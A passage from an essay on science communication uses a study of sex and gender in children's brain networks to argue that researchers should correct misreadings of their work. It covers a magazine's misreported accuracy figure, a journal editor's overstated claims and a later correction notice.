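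A team that sends its paper to outside experts should choose at least one who knows the measurement and one who knows the statistics, and include somebody likely to object. It should give them the full paper and enough time to read it, and should have no say in what they tell reporters. A critic may embarrass the team on the day of publication, but that is usually better than an embarrassing correction a month later, when the first story has already spread.

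### Correcting both sides

Some errors are simple and have no obvious politics. Scientific American's *Sex and Gender Map onto Different Brain Networks in Children* reported the failure with the children's own answers, which the press release had left out, but misreported the correlation of 0.77 for sex as "77 percent accuracy". If the model's scores for boys and girls follow bell curves of equal width, that correlation corresponds to about 89 per cent of children classified correctly. The article therefore understated how well sex could be predicted. The researchers could have prevented this mistake by stating the accuracy themselves, and researchers should correct such mistakes as readily as those that overstate their results.

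Correcting people on one's own side is harder. On the day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of the *Science* family of journals, cited the study to argue against Trump's new order defining sex and gender. In *Another Science family paper of interest on sex and gender*, he wrote that separate systems in the brain control sex and gender. The study had found that both correlate with brain connections, but it had not shown that those connections control either one.

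Thorp also wrote that predictions of gender were "no better than chance" after controlling for sex. That was true for the children's own answers but not quite for the parents'. If it had been true for both, the map of gender in the brain would have been noise, and Thorp could not have used it to show that gender has a separate system. He added that the data can't predict a gender binary, but the researchers never tried to predict one because they treated gender as a scale.

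The failed predictions don't prove that gender is imaginary, though someone on Trump's side could misuse the same numbers to argue that they do. The questionnaire was short, most children gave similar answers, and something can be real without showing up in a resting brain scan. Dhamala and colleagues warned against reading their results as support for gender essentialism, but readers can't learn from a general warning what is wrong with either of these arguments. An FAQ could address both explicitly.

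A team can't correct every bad post, and replying to an obscure one may only bring it more readers. It makes sense to focus on errors that have reached a large audience, a court or a legislature, and to apply the same standard to friends and opponents. Thorp gave readers an address for reporting problems with papers, so a short note would have been enough in that case. When researchers correct only their opponents, as Kosinski and Wang mostly did, readers have reason to think the researchers agree with everyone they didn't correct.

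Sometimes the misreading starts in the paper. In September 2024, two months after the brain study appeared, *Science Advances* posted a notice that a few sentences in the results and discussion had been reworded to avoid confusion about which analyses the researchers had done. The dated notice shows readers that the text has changed, but printing the old and new wording side by side would have been more useful. The abstract still has no effect size and still includes the claim that gender influences children's brain networks.
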